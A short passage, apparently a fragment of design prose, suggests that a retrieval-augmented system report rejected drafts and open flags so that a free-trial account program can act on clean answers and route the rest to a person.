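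A RAG system could likewise return each answer with the number of rejected drafts and any remaining flags. The program that opens free-trial accounts could then act on answers that passed the first check and send the rest to a person. Blocking degraded answers by default is safer for irreversible actions.
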